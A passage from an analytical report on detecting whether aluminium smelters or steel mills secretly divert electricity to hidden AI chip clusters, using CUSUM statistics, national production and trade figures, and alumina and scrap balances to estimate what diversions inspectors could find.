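He raises an alarm when the total passes a limit, such as 5. At a plant that diverts no electricity, z averages zero, so subtracting 0.5 each month pulls the total back towards zero. If an operator starts a 12 MW cluster at the example smelter, z rises to an average of 1. The total then climbs by about 0.5 a month and reaches 5 after roughly ten months.

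This test is well suited to finding a hidden cluster. *Modeling emergency department visit patterns for infectious disease complaints*, which uses it to look for outbreaks, says it is the best test for a constant excess that begins at an unknown time. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), a set of university lectures, recommends that the amount subtracted each month be half the change the inspector most wants to find. With that setting, no other test with the same rate of false alarms finds a change of that size sooner.

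JMP, which makes statistical software, compares CUSUM with a test that looks at each reading separately and raises an alarm at three standard deviations. With one reading a month and a standard deviation of 12 MW, its figures give these average waits at the example smelter:

| New diversion | Each month tested alone | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 months | 465 months |
| 6 MW | 155 months | 38 months |
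| 12 MW | 44 months | 10 months |
| 24 MW | 6 months | 4 months |
| 36 MW | 2 months | 2.6 months |
| 60 MW | 1 month | 1.7 months |

CUSUM gives fewer false alarms and detects small diversions much faster than the simple test, which is slightly quicker for large ones. A new diversion of 100 MW would be more than eight standard deviations, and either test should detect it within a month or two.

When CUSUM raises an alarm, it also gives a rough date for when the change began. Bourazas uses the date of the first reading after the total was last zero. The inspector can then ask what else happened at the plant around that time, such as a potline restart or a large delivery of electrical equipment.

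The detection times for small diversions are too optimistic for a real smelter because they assume that k stays fixed. Ordinary changes in the cells can move k by 2 or 3 per cent over several months, which is equivalent to 16 to 24 MW. CUSUM would detect that change as readily as a cluster drawing the same power, so ageing cells would probably cause many of the alarms below about 25 MW.

Slow changes also make one month's reading resemble the last, which makes false alarms more frequent. In Bourazas's example, a CUSUM test should give a false alarm every 200 readings on average, but gives one every 38 when successive readings have a correlation of 0.5. Counting metal in the wrong month has the opposite effect, because a high reading then tends to follow a low one. With a correlation of −0.5, false alarms come every 743 readings on average, but detection is also slower.

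The usual remedy is to model the pattern and test only what the model fails to predict. Burr and Hamada (2014), in *Smoothing and Time Series Modeling of Nuclear Material Accounting Data*, use a version of CUSUM in this way to find slow diversions of nuclear material. At a smelter, however, a model flexible enough to follow ageing cells could also follow a cluster that grows by 1 MW a month, so the test could miss it. Similarly, an inspector who updated the baseline every year would see an increase of 12 MW each year and might never add up the increases. He should also keep the original baseline and ask the operator to explain the whole rise since it was set.

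CUSUM is also a poor choice for comparing a plant with an outside standard. Avenhaus and colleagues show that a persistent error has the same effect as changing the amount subtracted each period. At the example smelter, a standard that was 2 per cent too low would add 14 to 16 MW to every month's reading, so a plant that diverted no electricity would set off the alarm in well under a year.

### A hundred plants

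An agreement would cover many plants, so some false alarms would be likely even if they were rare at any one plant. Testing a hundred plants monthly means 1,200 tests a year. If the inspectorate accepted a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in each test, it would expect about 60 a year. At 1 per cent it would expect 12, and with a threshold of three standard deviations, fewer than two.

The inspectorate could also set the alarm level from the total number of false alarms it would accept. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5 per cent, it would have to limit the false-alarm probability of each of the 1,200 tests to about 0.004 per cent, which means setting the alarm at 3.9 standard deviations instead of three. For a monthly comparison with the plant's own history, the alarm level would rise from 36 to 47 MW, still less than half of the example diversion.

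An inspector could also raise CUSUM's limit to reduce false alarms. With the limit at 5, an inspector who looked only for excess consumption could expect a false alarm at each plant about every 940 months, or about one every nine months across a hundred plants. Raising the limit to 7.5 would reduce the rate across those plants to about one a decade. By an approximation that Bourazas gives, CUSUM would then take about 15 months instead of 10 to find a 12 MW diversion.

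Bourazas notes that factories often use CUSUM and the single-reading test together to catch both small and large changes. Avenhaus and colleagues advise against applying every available test, because each adds its own false alarms and the total gets out of control. Using two tests, each with a stricter limit on false alarms, would be a reasonable compromise.

Misjudging the error in k would cause far more trouble than the number of tests. Suppose the inspectorate believed it knew k to 2 per cent at every plant and set its alarms accordingly, but the true error was 5 per cent. About 12 of the hundred plants would exceed the alarm threshold even though all were honest. They would exceed it every month, because the standard would stay wrong, and the inspectorate would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

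### Dividing the cluster

A state could divide 100 MW among several smelters if it could still link the chips well enough for its purposes. The inspector could then add up the unexplained electricity across the smelters. If the errors in k are independent from plant to plant, they partly cancel in the sum, but the diverted power still adds up to 100 MW.

| Smelters used | Diverted at each | Gap at each plant | Gap in the sum |
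|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 MW | 7.1 standard deviations | 7.1 |
| 2 | 50 MW | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 25 MW | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10 MW | 0.6 | 2.0 |

With four smelters, none of the plants looks suspicious alone, but their sum just crosses the threshold. With ten, even the sum falls short. These figures overstate the inspector's chances, because he would not know which plants to add up. If the state had 30 smelters of this size and used ten, the sum for all 30 would be only about 1.1 standard deviations. He could try many combinations of plants, but some would look suspicious by chance.

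The estimates for different plants can also share the same error. If the inspector took k for all ten plants from the same out-of-date study, every estimate might be wrong in the same direction, and the errors would not cancel in the total.

Comparing plants with their own histories would work better if all the clusters started together. Ten 10 MW clusters would then raise the monthly sum by 2.6 standard deviations, and CUSUM would usually detect the increase within about three months. A state willing to wait would start them at different times, preferably when a potline was restarting or a new casthouse was opening.

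### Innocent reasons for a high reading

Energy managers find it hard to explain an excess after detecting one. Hilliard and Jamieson's *Recursive Estimates as an Extension to CUSUM-based Energy Monitoring & Targeting* describes managers who have to separate the effects of several known changes while looking for unknown ones. Earni and Therkelsen (2020) find that changes in production are fairly easy to allow for, but that changes in things that normally stay fixed, such as operating hours or floor area, are harder to notice and correct for.

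At a smelter the likely causes would leave different traces:

| Innocent cause | Apparent diversion at the example smelter | What would separate it from a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| The meter covers the whole site and the standard covers only the cells | 57 MW | The gap is there from the first month and disappears when both use the same definition |
| Average cell voltage rises by 0.1 volts | 19 MW | The potline's voltage record shows the rise |
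| Current efficiency falls by one percentage point | 9 MW | The electricity did pass through the cells, but they made less metal from the same current |
| The operator raises the current by 10 per cent | about 40 MW | The current record shows the increase, and output rises too |
| A potline restarts | Varies | The excess fades over some months, and the cell logs show the restart |
| A day's metal slips into the next month's count | 26 MW for one month | The next month's reading is too low by as much |
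| The site meter drifts | Varies | The grid operator's own meter disagrees |
| A new furnace or anode press starts up | Varies | The equipment has its own supply cable and an inspector can see it |

Most of these causes lie inside the potlines, so a meter there would settle many cases. Subtracting its reading from the site's total leaves a remainder that does not depend on k.

In the example, legitimate equipment outside the cells uses about 57 MW. If the inspector knew that figure to 10 per cent and both meters were accurate to 0.5 per cent, the combined error would be about 8 MW and the alarm level about 24 MW. That is a little over half the level he could reach with a good estimate of k, and it would not depend on how the operator had freed the power. The check would also work for a cluster that was already running when the records began. A 10 MW cluster would still go undetected unless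 he also metered the casthouse, the anode plant and the other large loads.

An excess that remained after these checks would show that something undeclared was using electricity, but not what. An owner with cheap power might be mining bitcoin in a spare hall or supplying a neighbouring factory, and either could look much like AI chips on a meter.

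## Would the lost output show in national statistics and trade figures?

If the example smelter were in China, national statistics would not reveal the diversion. Chinese plants will probably make more than 46 million tonnes of aluminium in 2026. A loss of 62,500 tonnes is 0.14 per cent of that, much less than the gap of about 3 per cent between the two main counts of Chinese output. In a country with a single smelter, the same loss could be an eighth of national output, and other countries' customs records might help to confirm it.

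Inspectors would use these figures mainly when they had no right to enter the plant. Production and trade figures can reveal a diversion only if it reduces output. If the operator buys the extra 100 MW instead, only electricity statistics could show a difference.

### Who counts the metal

The International Aluminium Institute's *Primary Aluminium Production* is the broadest monthly count of primary aluminium output. It covers liquid metal that smelters weigh after siphoning it from the cells, so casting and scrap do not distort the figures. Companies report voluntarily. The institute estimates China's output using information from consultancies and the Chinese industry association, and also estimates output from plants elsewhere that do not report, including those in Iran, Malaysia and North Korea.

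These estimates made up 63 per cent of the institute's figure for world output in 2025. The total was 73.78 million tonnes, according to ПРАЙМ's *Мировое производство первичного алюминия выросло в 2025 году* (2026), a Russian news-agency report. China accounted for 44.2 million tonnes and the non-reporting plants for 2.52 million.

The estimate for non-reporting plants would probably not reveal a loss at any one of them. It was 2.52 million tonnes in both 2024 and 2025, or about 6,900 tonnes a day. *IAI* (2026), a Russian trade report from Металлургический бюллетень, gives the same daily figure for September 2026 and 7,500 tonnes for October. That rise is more than three times the example smelter's daily loss, so an Iranian smelter could lose an eighth of its output without anyone noticing in the total.

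China's official total comes from its National Bureau of Statistics, whose monthly industrial survey covers firms with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (国家统计局, 2024). At the November 2026 price of about 22,700 yuan a tonne in TGRT Haber's *Çin’den gelen rakamlar piyasayı karıştırdı* (2026), a smelter would reach that revenue by selling less than 900 tonnes a year, so the survey should include every working smelter. The set of firms changes each year, and the bureau calculates growth by comparing the current firms' output with the output they report for the previous year. Growth calculated from two published totals can therefore differ from the official rate.

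Commercial surveys offer a partial check on the bureau's figures. The consultancy Mysteel surveys 89 Chinese smelters, and its result for May 2026 was broadly in line with the official 3.89 million tonnes, according to AlCircle's *NBS*. SMM is faster, and published its September estimate on 30 September in *September Liquid Aluminum Ratio Missed Expectations; Slight Decline Expected in October* (2026). But in May it had revised monthly figures going back to 2023, partly because of what listed companies had since disclosed, according to its *Revision of Domestic Primary Aluminum Output Data* (2026).

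The US Geological Survey publishes monthly figures for American aluminium and a yearly table for the world. In February 2026, *Aluminum* (Merrill, 2026) still marked the 2024 output of Brazil, India, Malaysia and Norway as estimates, and had revised Malaysia's figure "significantly".

For steel, worldsteel (2026) collects monthly figures from 70 countries that make about 98 per cent of the world's crude steel.

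| Count | Coverage | Delay before a month's figure appears | Estimates and revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Aluminium Institute | World aluminium, by region | About three weeks | Estimates were 63% of the 2025 total; the Gulf figure for September 2026 rose 6% within a month |
| National Bureau of Statistics | Chinese firms above the revenue threshold | Two to three weeks | The total for January to September 2026 fell by about 30,000 t within a month |
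| SMM | Chinese smelters | None | Changes reach back to 2023 |
| USGS | American aluminium | About four months for December 2025 | Estimates supply about 13% of the recycled metal |
| worldsteel | Crude steel in 70 countries | Under four weeks | About 2% of world steel is outside the count |

News reports can add errors. In January 2025 the institute merged its figures for Russia and eastern Europe with those for the rest of Europe. A year later TASS's *Global aluminum production gain 1.05% in 2025* reported that output in Russia and eastern Europe had grown 1.7 times. Merrill reports almost no change in Russian output, so the merger probably explains the whole increase. TASS also reported a 1 per cent fall in Asian output outside China, while ПРАЙМ reported a 1 per cent rise to the same total. The two reports imply 2024 figures that differ by 100,000 tonnes, more than the example smelter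 would lose in a year.

### The loss against China's total

The statistics bureau counted 38.85 million tonnes in the first ten months of 2026, according to 凤凰网. The institute estimated 37.7 million for the same months, according to Металлургический бюллетень. The difference of 1.15 million tonnes is about 18 times the example smelter's annual loss.

An analyst cannot simply subtract the difference between the institute's and the bureau's figures, because it changes. It was about 820,000 tonnes for the whole of 2025. In October 2026 the institute's figure was the higher one, at 3.87 million tonnes against the bureau's 3.85 million.

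The bureau's monthly figures are also erratic. Interfax's *Китай в сентябре увеличил выпуск алюминия на 3,1%* gives 3.91 million tonnes for September, or 130,300 a day, but the October figure works out at 124,200 a day. If both are right, China's output fell within a month by more than four of the example smelters produce. The institute put Chinese output at about 125,000 tonnes a day in both months. September's rate would also come to 47.6 million tonnes over a year, more than the 46.3 million tonnes of installed capacity that SMM reports. Some smelters probably reported metal in the wrong month.

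Similar swings in reported output made people suspicious ten years ago. *China's aluminium output data fail to carry conviction* (Bose) argued that a line of 300 cells takes about six months to bring back into production, so real output cannot fall and recover as quickly as the reported figures did.

The example smelter would lose about 171 tonnes of metal a day for every 100 MW diverted. The last column shows how large a diversion each discrepancy below would hide at that rate.

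| Difference between published figures | Tonnes a day | Equivalent diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf output in September 2026, first and revised figures | 630 | 370 MW |
| Chinese output in 2025, bureau and institute | 2,200 | 1.3 GW |
| Chinese output in January–October 2026, bureau and institute | 3,800 | 2.2 GW |
| The bureau's figures for September and October 2026 | 6,100 | 3.6 GW |
| Chinese output in June 2017, official figure and a consultancy's | 6,300 | 3.7 GW |

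The last row comes from *All eyes on China's aluminium sector but little clarity*, a Gulf Times column by Andy Home of Reuters. Revisions can be just as large. In an earlier Gulf Times column, *Global aluminium production declines by 1.6% in January*, Home noted that China had added about 4 million tonnes to its figures for 2011 to 2014.

A diversion would therefore probably have to exceed 2 GW to stand out in Chinese output figures. That is more than twice the power of Colossus 2, the largest AI site in operation.

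Even a 2 GW diversion might attract little attention, because nobody knows exactly how much metal China should have made. The bureau reported that output grew by 3.5 per cent, or about 1.3 million tonnes, in the first ten months of 2026. A 2 GW diversion that began in January would have cancelled about 1 million tonnes of that growth. Officials could have attributed the slower growth to the 45-million-tonne limit on smelting capacity, which has been in force since 2017, according to Világgazdaság's *Ellentétes trendek Kínában* (2026).

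Steel statistics would be no better at revealing the loss. An operator who diverted 100 MW from arc furnaces would give up about 1.95 million tonnes of steel a year, if he had enough furnaces to use that much power. That is 0.2 per cent of the 961 million tonnes that China made in 2025. Chinese output fell by 1.7 million tonnes between November and December of that year, according to Világgazdaság's figures. In Italy, the loss would be about 9 per cent of national output and easy to notice. Output at an integrated steelworks might not fall at all, because the operator could run the cluster on furnace gas or extra fuel.

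### Electricity statistics

The International Aluminium Institute's electricity statistics have the same gaps as its production figures. International energy statistics usually combine aluminium with copper, zinc and other non-ferrous metals, so they do not show how much electricity aluminium smelters used.

China has a precise definition of the electricity used in aluminium smelting. According to a document on the Beijing city government's website, it covers the alternating current used to make liquid aluminium, including the electricity for starting cells, rectifying the current, cleaning the fumes and running compressors. It includes electricity from captive power plants as well as purchased electricity, which is useful because a utility's sales figures would omit what a smelter generates itself.

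The smelter decides which electricity to count when it reports electricity use per tonne of metal. If 100 MW went to a hidden cluster, the operator could exclude it on the grounds that it made no metal, and the reported figure would look normal. An inspector would need to know the site's total electricity supply to find the omission.

The cluster's 0.876 TWh a year would also be too small to notice in the national total. S&P Global put electricity use by all Chinese smelters in 2023 at 559.4 TWh, more than 600 times as much. The choice of which loads to count affects the total far more than the cluster does. If casting, anode-making and other site loads use 0.4 MWh a tonne, as in the example smelter, including them would add about 18 TWh to China's total.

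Figures for individual plants would be much more useful than totals, and governments often have them. The Shanghai statistics bureau's reporting rules, which follow the national system, require firms to supply true and complete data and statisticians to keep business secrets confidential. An inspectorate could ask a government for a smelter's statistical returns, but outsiders see only the totals and whatever listed companies publish.

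New Zealand is more open. The Electricity Authority and Rio Tinto both published figures for the Tiwai Point aluminium smelter, so outsiders could compare the electricity it used with the metal it produced.

### The shocks of 2026

The war in the Gulf reduced aluminium output by far more than the example diversion would. USGS's *Aluminum in December 2025* (2026) describes the losses at the region's smelters. In early March, the Qatalum smelter in Qatar cut production to about 60 per cent of its 648,000-tonne annual capacity because of disruptions to its energy supply. Aluminium Bahrain, which has a capacity of 1.62 million tonnes, stopped three potlines to save raw materials, cutting its output by 19 per cent. On 28 March, Iranian missiles and drones damaged its plant. Another attack the same day forced an emergency shutdown at the Al Taweelah smelter in the United Arab Emirates, and the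 owner estimated that full recovery could take up to a year.

Gulf output in the first ten months of 2026 was 30 per cent lower than a year before, according to Металлургический бюллетень. The region made 6.16 million tonnes in all of 2025, so the loss was about 1.5 million tonnes. The smelters were recovering by October, but Free Press Journal's *Global Aluminium Production Hits 6.25 Million Tonnes In October* (2026) reports output of only 352,000 tonnes that month, nearly a third less than in October 2025. That month's shortfall was almost three times the example smelter's annual loss.

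A damaged smelter would be good cover for a hidden cluster because people would already expect it to make less metal. Aluminium Bahrain stopped three lines to save raw materials, not electricity. They had made about 308,000 tonnes a year, which at 14 MWh a tonne would have taken about 490 MW. Nothing suggests that the company used that power for anything hidden. But a state in that position could divert 100 MW and blame the lost output on slow repairs. The loss would not stand out in regional statistics, where Gulf output rose by about 500 tonnes a day between September and October, three times what the diversion would take away.

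A closure shows up clearly in the figures for a smaller region. The Mozal smelter in Mozambique stopped on 15 March 2026 after its owners failed to get a competitive long-term power contract. Africa made 1.62 million tonnes of aluminium in 2025, or about 4,440 tonnes a day, and by October 2026 it was making 2,810 tonnes a day. That is a fall of about 595,000 tonnes a year, and Mozal's closure probably accounts for nearly all of it.

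A loss of 171 tonnes a day would be 6 per cent of what remained of Africa's output in October, so an analyst might notice it. The analyst could not identify the plant from the institute's figures, because they combine South Africa, Egypt, Cameroon and other producers.

### Apparent consumption

Apparent consumption is an estimate of how much metal a country used, calculated as production plus imports and withdrawals from stock, minus exports. An analyst can use it to check whether a country's production figure is plausible. If a smelter reported metal it had not made, apparent consumption would be higher than the amount factories actually used.

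Merrill's figures for the United States in 2024 show how the calculation works:

| | Thousand tonnes |
|---|---|
| Metal made by smelters | 676 |
| Plus metal recovered from old scrap | 1,560 |
| Plus imports of metal and semi-finished products | 4,840 |
| Minus exports of metal and semi-finished products | 1,360 |
| Plus the fall in industry stocks | 130 |
| Minus the rise in London Metal Exchange stocks in American warehouses | 11 |
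| Apparent consumption | 5,835 |

Merrill publishes 5,830, which matches the sum to within rounding. The calculation includes old scrap, such as used cans and car parts, because it brings metal back into use. It leaves out new scrap, the offcuts from factories, because that metal has already been counted as smelter output or as an import.

The example smelter's loss would be about 1 per cent of this total. To notice it, an analyst would need a separate measure of how much aluminium American factories had used, accurate to well under 1 per cent.

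The inputs are not that accurate. In February 2026 Merrill estimated that the country had imported 4.4 million tonnes of metal and semi-finished products in 2025 and exported 890,000. By April the USGS had put imports at 4.22 million and exports at about 848,000. The new figures, together with a small change in smelter output, reduced apparent consumption before stock changes by about 134,000 tonnes, more than twice the example smelter's annual loss.

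### Stocks and recycled metal

Stocks make the balance uncertain because metal can be stored for years between the smelter and the factory. American industry stocks fell by 130,000 tonnes in 2024, and Merrill estimated that they rose by 110,000 tonnes in 2025. Either change is larger than the example smelter's loss. The figures cover producers in the United States and Canada, and the USGS had no figures for the last three months of 2025 when it published its December survey.

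Exchange warehouses report their stocks more regularly but hold only some of the metal. In November 2026 the London Metal Exchange's warehouses held 226,975 tonnes, down 55 per cent since January, according to TGRT Haber. That is a drop of about 277,000 tonnes. Buyers may have used the metal or moved it to private warehouses that do not publish their stocks.

Private stockpiles can be very large. In 2016 the Wall Street Journal reported that nearly a million tonnes of aluminium was stored in San José Iturbide, in central Mexico. People in the American aluminium industry linked it to Liu Zhongtian, the founder of China Zhongwang, a large Chinese maker of aluminium products, but he denied any connection. The stockpile equalled 16 years of the example smelter's lost output. Unless analysts knew to include it in the stock figures, they would have counted the metal as consumed in Mexico when no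 factory had used it.

Ingot stocks are a particularly poor guide to smelter output in China. SMM estimates that 78.2 per cent of Chinese aluminium output in September 2026 left the smelters as liquid metal for nearby factories. Total output was 2.2 per cent higher than a year earlier, but ingot casting was 6.2 per cent lower, so an analyst who watched only ingots might have concluded that output had fallen.

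Recycled aluminium makes the balance even less certain. About 80 per cent of the aluminium that the United States produces is recycled, according to 凤凰网, mostly in gas-fired furnaces that use little electricity. A country could therefore replace the example smelter's missing metal with recycled metal while using little of the diverted power. Customs codes distinguish pure aluminium from alloys, but an ingot's code does not show whether the metal came from a smelter or from scrap.

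The scrap figures also depend on estimates. In December 2025 American firms reported recovering 239,000 tonnes of aluminium from scrap, and the USGS raised this to 275,000 to allow for firms that had not reported. Two monthly adjustments of that size, 36,000 tonnes each, exceed the example smelter's lost output for a year.

Dross, the metal-bearing waste that workers skim off molten aluminium, is even harder to count. Firms in the survey melted or used about 547,000 tonnes of it in 2025. According to the USGS, 15 to 50 per cent of dross by weight is recoverable aluminium, so those firms' dross could have contained 82,000 to 274,000 tonnes of the metal.

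### When two countries record the same shipment

A country trying to hide a fall in output could publish false export figures, but it would find it harder to change its customers' import records. Analysts call the exporter's and importer's records of the same shipment mirror trade data. An inspector could add up the imports that all other countries recorded from the smelter's country and compare the total with the exports that country declared.

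Exporters' and importers' records often disagree for innocent reasons. Importers usually include freight and insurance in the value of a shipment, while exporters leave them out, so an inspector should compare weights. Weights can also differ because of goods in transit. The United States imported 478,000 tonnes of unworked aluminium from the United Arab Emirates in 2025. If a voyage took six weeks, about 55,000 tonnes would be at sea at any time, already in the exporter's records but not yet in the importer's. In steady trade, the amounts at sea at the start and end of the year nearly cancel, but they would not in a year when war closed the Strait of Hormuz.

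Metal sometimes passes through a third country before it reaches its final buyer. If a trader stores Bahraini aluminium in Malaysia and later sells it to Japan, Bahrain may record an export to Malaysia, while Japan records an import from Bahrain. Trade records can also disagree because countries define their trading partners differently. American statistics combine Hong Kong with China, so comparing them with mainland Chinese records alone would show a gap.

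The two customs services can also put the same goods under different product codes. One might record a shipment as unworked alloy and the other as bars. Chinese export totals combine unworked aluminium and its alloys with semi-finished products. ПРАЙМ's *Китай в январе-октябре нарастил экспорт алюминия на 17,8%* (2026) reports that these exports reached 5.9 million tonnes in the first ten months of 2026. At October's rate of 594,000 tonnes a month, a little over three days of exports would equal the example smelter's annual loss.

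An inspector looking for a hidden cluster could easily find customs fraud instead, because some traders lie about their shipments. The United States doubled its aluminium tariff to 50 per cent for most countries by June 2025. In August it added more than 400 product codes to the tariff, and importers of those goods pay it only on the aluminium content. Importers therefore have a reason to understate the aluminium in a product or describe the product as something else.

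### Where trade figures could help

The same loss is much easier to see where national output is small. These shares use the institute's world total, the official Chinese figure and USGS figures for the other countries:

| Place | Aluminium made in 2025 | The loss of 62,500 t as a share |
|---|---|---|
| World | 73.8 million t | 0.08% |
| China | 45.0 million t | 0.14% |
| Canada | 3.3 million t | 1.9% |
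| United Arab Emirates | 2.7 million t | 2.3% |
| Bahrain | 1.6 million t | 3.9% |
| Iceland | 0.75 million t | 8.3% |
| United States | 0.66 million t | 9.4% |
| A country with only the example smelter | 0.5 million t | 12.5% |

US trade figures would be a poor check because the country imports most of its aluminium and recycles so much. Its production figures would be more useful, since it makes little aluminium for its size and only four smelters were working in 2025. But an ordinary restart could still hide most of the loss. Reuters reports that Century Aluminum is bringing back 50,000 tonnes of annual capacity at its Mount Holly smelter in South Carolina, which would replace four-fifths of the missing metal in the national total.

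Trade figures would work best for a country that had one smelter, little scrap and almost no factories that used aluminium. If it normally exported all 500,000 tonnes, the diversion would reduce its exports to 437,500. If the importers' combined figure had a standard deviation of 3 per cent, or 15,000 tonnes, the fall would be about four standard deviations. If the standard deviation were 5 per cent, the fall would be only two and a half standard deviations, so the inspector would probably want a second year of data.

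An analyst checking trade figures for lost aluminium output would have to count semi-finished products as well as ingots. In 2025 the United States imported 136,000 tonnes of unworked aluminium and 24,800 tonnes of semi-finished products from Bahrain. If Bahrain rolled more of its metal at home, its exports of unworked aluminium would fall even if the smelter made as much as before.

The smelter's stock could delay the discovery. If it held about 83,000 tonnes, or two months' output, when the diversion began, the owner could keep exports level for 16 months by selling from that stock. Importers' records would show no drop until then.

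Even a confirmed fall in exports would not show why the smelter was making less. Merrill estimates that Iceland had about 130,000 tonnes of unused smelting capacity in 2025, twice what the example diversion would leave idle. An inspector would need to know whether the electricity for that capacity was also unused.

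## Could a plant hide the gap by reporting metal it never made?

A private owner would struggle to report false output for a year, because suppliers, hauliers and customers keep their own records. A state that controls customs, tax and rail records could make most of the paperwork agree. An inspector would then want to measure output without the plant's help. Researchers have tried this by sampling gases in the atmosphere and by measuring heat by satellite, but neither method is precise enough to reveal a 12 per cent fall at one site.

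Over-reporting means declaring more output than the plant made, so that its electricity use and output appear to match. In the running example, the smelter makes 437,500 tonnes and reports 500,000. Dividing its electricity use by the reported output gives 14.0 MWh a tonne, so none of the electricity appears unexplained.

Reporting metal that was never made hides the gap only if the operator took the power from the potlines. If the operator bought an extra 100 MW instead, he would have to report about 562,500 tonnes to account for it, from a plant that can make only 500,000.

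### What the invented metal should have used

In a smelter's overall reaction, 204 grams of alumina and 36 grams of carbon give 108 grams of aluminium. A tonne of metal therefore needs at least 1.89 tonnes of alumina and 0.33 tonnes of carbon.

Smelters use slightly more alumina than this, typically about 1.93 tonnes, because the powder contains some moisture and some of the powder blows away as dust. They use a good deal more carbon, around 0.42 tonnes, mostly because the hot anodes also burn in air. These figures are approximate and vary by plant.

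| | For the 437,500 t made | For the 500,000 t reported | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alumina | 844,000 t | 965,000 t | 121,000 t |
| Carbon | 184,000 t | 210,000 t | 26,000 t |
| Sales at $3,000 a tonne | $1,312 million | $1,500 million | $188 million |

The missing alumina would fill three ships carrying 40,000 tonnes each. The falsely reported metal would fill 2,500 lorries at 25 tonnes each, or about seven a day.

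Alumina is the most useful of these records. If the smelter received 844,000 tonnes of it and claimed 500,000 tonnes of metal, it would appear to use 1.69 tonnes of alumina per tonne of aluminium. That is below the chemical minimum, so better equipment could not explain it. An operator who normally used 1.93 tonnes could invent about 10,600 tonnes of metal a year before the reported ratio fell below the minimum, which would hide 17 MW. An inspector who knew the plant's usual ratio would become suspicious well before that.

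Apparent carbon use would fall to 0.37 tonnes per tonne of metal, which would be remarkably good but is not impossible. Carbon use is also harder to track, because most smelters make their own anodes. An inspector would have to follow deliveries of petroleum coke and pitch, and allow for the worn anodes that the plant grinds up and reuses. At smelters that buy their anodes, the inspector could count them. The *MPP Aluminium Technical Appendix*, from Mission Possible Partnership, a group that plans the decarbonisation of heavy industry, estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of the world's anode capacity is at plants away from smelters that sell to them on the open market.

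The operator would also have to falsify the potline records. With an eighth of the cells switched off, the current through the rest could not have made the reported 500,000 tonnes, because that would require a current efficiency of 107 per cent.

### How precise an alumina balance would be

The inspector can calculate how much alumina the plant used by adding deliveries to the opening stock and subtracting the closing stock. Suppose the smelter keeps about 80,000 tonnes on site and he can measure that to 5 per cent. Suppose the delivery figures are accurate to 0.5 per cent and he knows the plant's alumina ratio to 1 per cent. Over a year, the combined error would have a standard deviation of about 11,000 tonnes of alumina, so the shortfall of 121,000 tonnes would be eleven standard deviations.

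The balance is much weaker over a month, when the shortfall is only 10,000 tonnes and the error in the two stock measurements is nearly 6,000. The shortfall would pass three standard deviations after about two months.

An inspector could also ignore the reported output and calculate it from the alumina, in which case the operator would gain nothing by inventing metal. The 11,000-tonne error in the alumina figure corresponds to 5,700 tonnes of metal. If the inspector still knew the plant's normal electricity use per tonne to 2 per cent, using this estimate in the electricity check would raise the alarm level only from 42 MW to about 50 MW.

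The alumina ratio also has an advantage over electricity use per tonne, which differs by more than a quarter between smelters. The same chemistry determines the ratio at every smelter, so an inspector could judge a plant on the first visit, without years of records.

### Covering false output with real trades

An operator who expected these checks could back up his false figures by buying 62,500 tonnes of aluminium a year elsewhere, bringing it in secretly and selling it as his own. His sales would then match his reported output, and his customers would receive the metal they ordered. He would recover most of the purchase price, losing only the cost of freight, handling and perhaps recasting. At $100 a tonne, that would be about $6 million a year, which is very little compared with the cluster's cost of around $3 billion.

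An operator could also replace the missing tonnes by melting scrap in the casthouse. But scrap usually contains copper, magnesium or silicon from its earlier use, while metal fresh from a cell contains very little of them. Customers buying pure aluminium would notice if an eighth of it were replaced with mixed scrap.

Neither trick deals with the alumina. The operator would have to buy 121,000 tonnes he did not need, then store or resell it. If he stored it, the pile would grow by about 120,000 cubic metres a year. If he resold it in secret, about 13 lorries a day would carry alumina out of a plant that should only receive it, while others brought in the aluminium the plant was supposed to be making. Even if the paperwork were perfect, someone who weighed and looked inside every lorry at the gate would soon discover the fraud.

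An alumina shortfall would show that the plant's output figure was false, and the inspector would then have to recalculate the unexplained electricity using a better figure. It would not prove that the plant was running a cluster, because smelters can have other reasons to exaggerate their output, such as China's electricity tariff.

### Invented steel hides much less electricity

Over-reporting hardly helps the operator of an arc-furnace mill, because each tonne of steel takes so little electricity. An invented tonne of steel accounts for only 0.45 MWh, compared with 14 MWh for aluminium. To cover the whole 100 MW, the operator would have to invent about 1.95 million tonnes a year, more than many mills make.

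A tonne of steel from scrap needs very roughly 1.1 tonnes of scrap, 40 kg of lime and 2 kg of graphite electrodes, which wear away as the arc burns. The false output would therefore need these supplies:

| | To hide 100 MW | To hide 17 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Invented steel | 1.95 million t | 330,000 t |
| Scrap | 2.1 million t | 360,000 t |
| Lime | 78,000 t | 13,000 t |
| Electrodes | 3,900 t | 660 t |

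Scrap is dirtier in some months than in others, so a balance might be wrong by 5 per cent. At a mill making 1.5 million tonnes a year, that is 75,000 tonnes of steel, which would take less than 4 MW to make. A scrap balance can therefore be far less exact than an alumina balance and still limit the power hidden by over-reporting to what a small cluster would use.

Lime is a poorer guide because the amount a furnace needs depends on the scrap and the grade of steel. Graphite electrodes wear according to the current and how long the arc is on, as well as the tonnes produced, so they are more useful as a rough check on how much electricity went through the furnace. Electricity diverted to chips would not wear them.

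### What metal-trade frauds show about paper

Traders have often used false documents to borrow money against metal that did not exist or that they had already pledged to someone else. These frauds involved warehouse stocks rather than smelter production, but they show how long false records can go undetected when nobody checks them against the metal.

The best-known case emerged in 2014 at the Chinese port of Qingdao, where a trading company, Decheng Mining, was suspected of using duplicate warehouse receipts to raise several loans on the same cargo. AJOT's *China port fraud probe prompted by corruption inquiry* reports that the investigation grew out of a corruption inquiry, apparently not a routine stock check. Sources put the cargo involved at about 20,000 tonnes of copper, nearly 100,000 tonnes of aluminium and 200,000 tonnes of alumina, together worth about $390 million.

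The port gave different figures, 70,000 to 80,000 tonnes of aluminium and 300,000 tonnes of alumina, according to the South China Morning Post's *Qingdao Port says 400,000 tonnes of metals involved in financing fraud*. The aluminium alone was a little more than the example smelter would have to falsely report in a year.

A court later found that Decheng's parent company had raised 12.3 billion yuan using fake receipts or certificates for metal at Qingdao and a second port, Zawya reports. That was about $2 billion at the time, five times the early estimate of what the metal at Qingdao was worth. Estimates of the total losses passed $3 billion.

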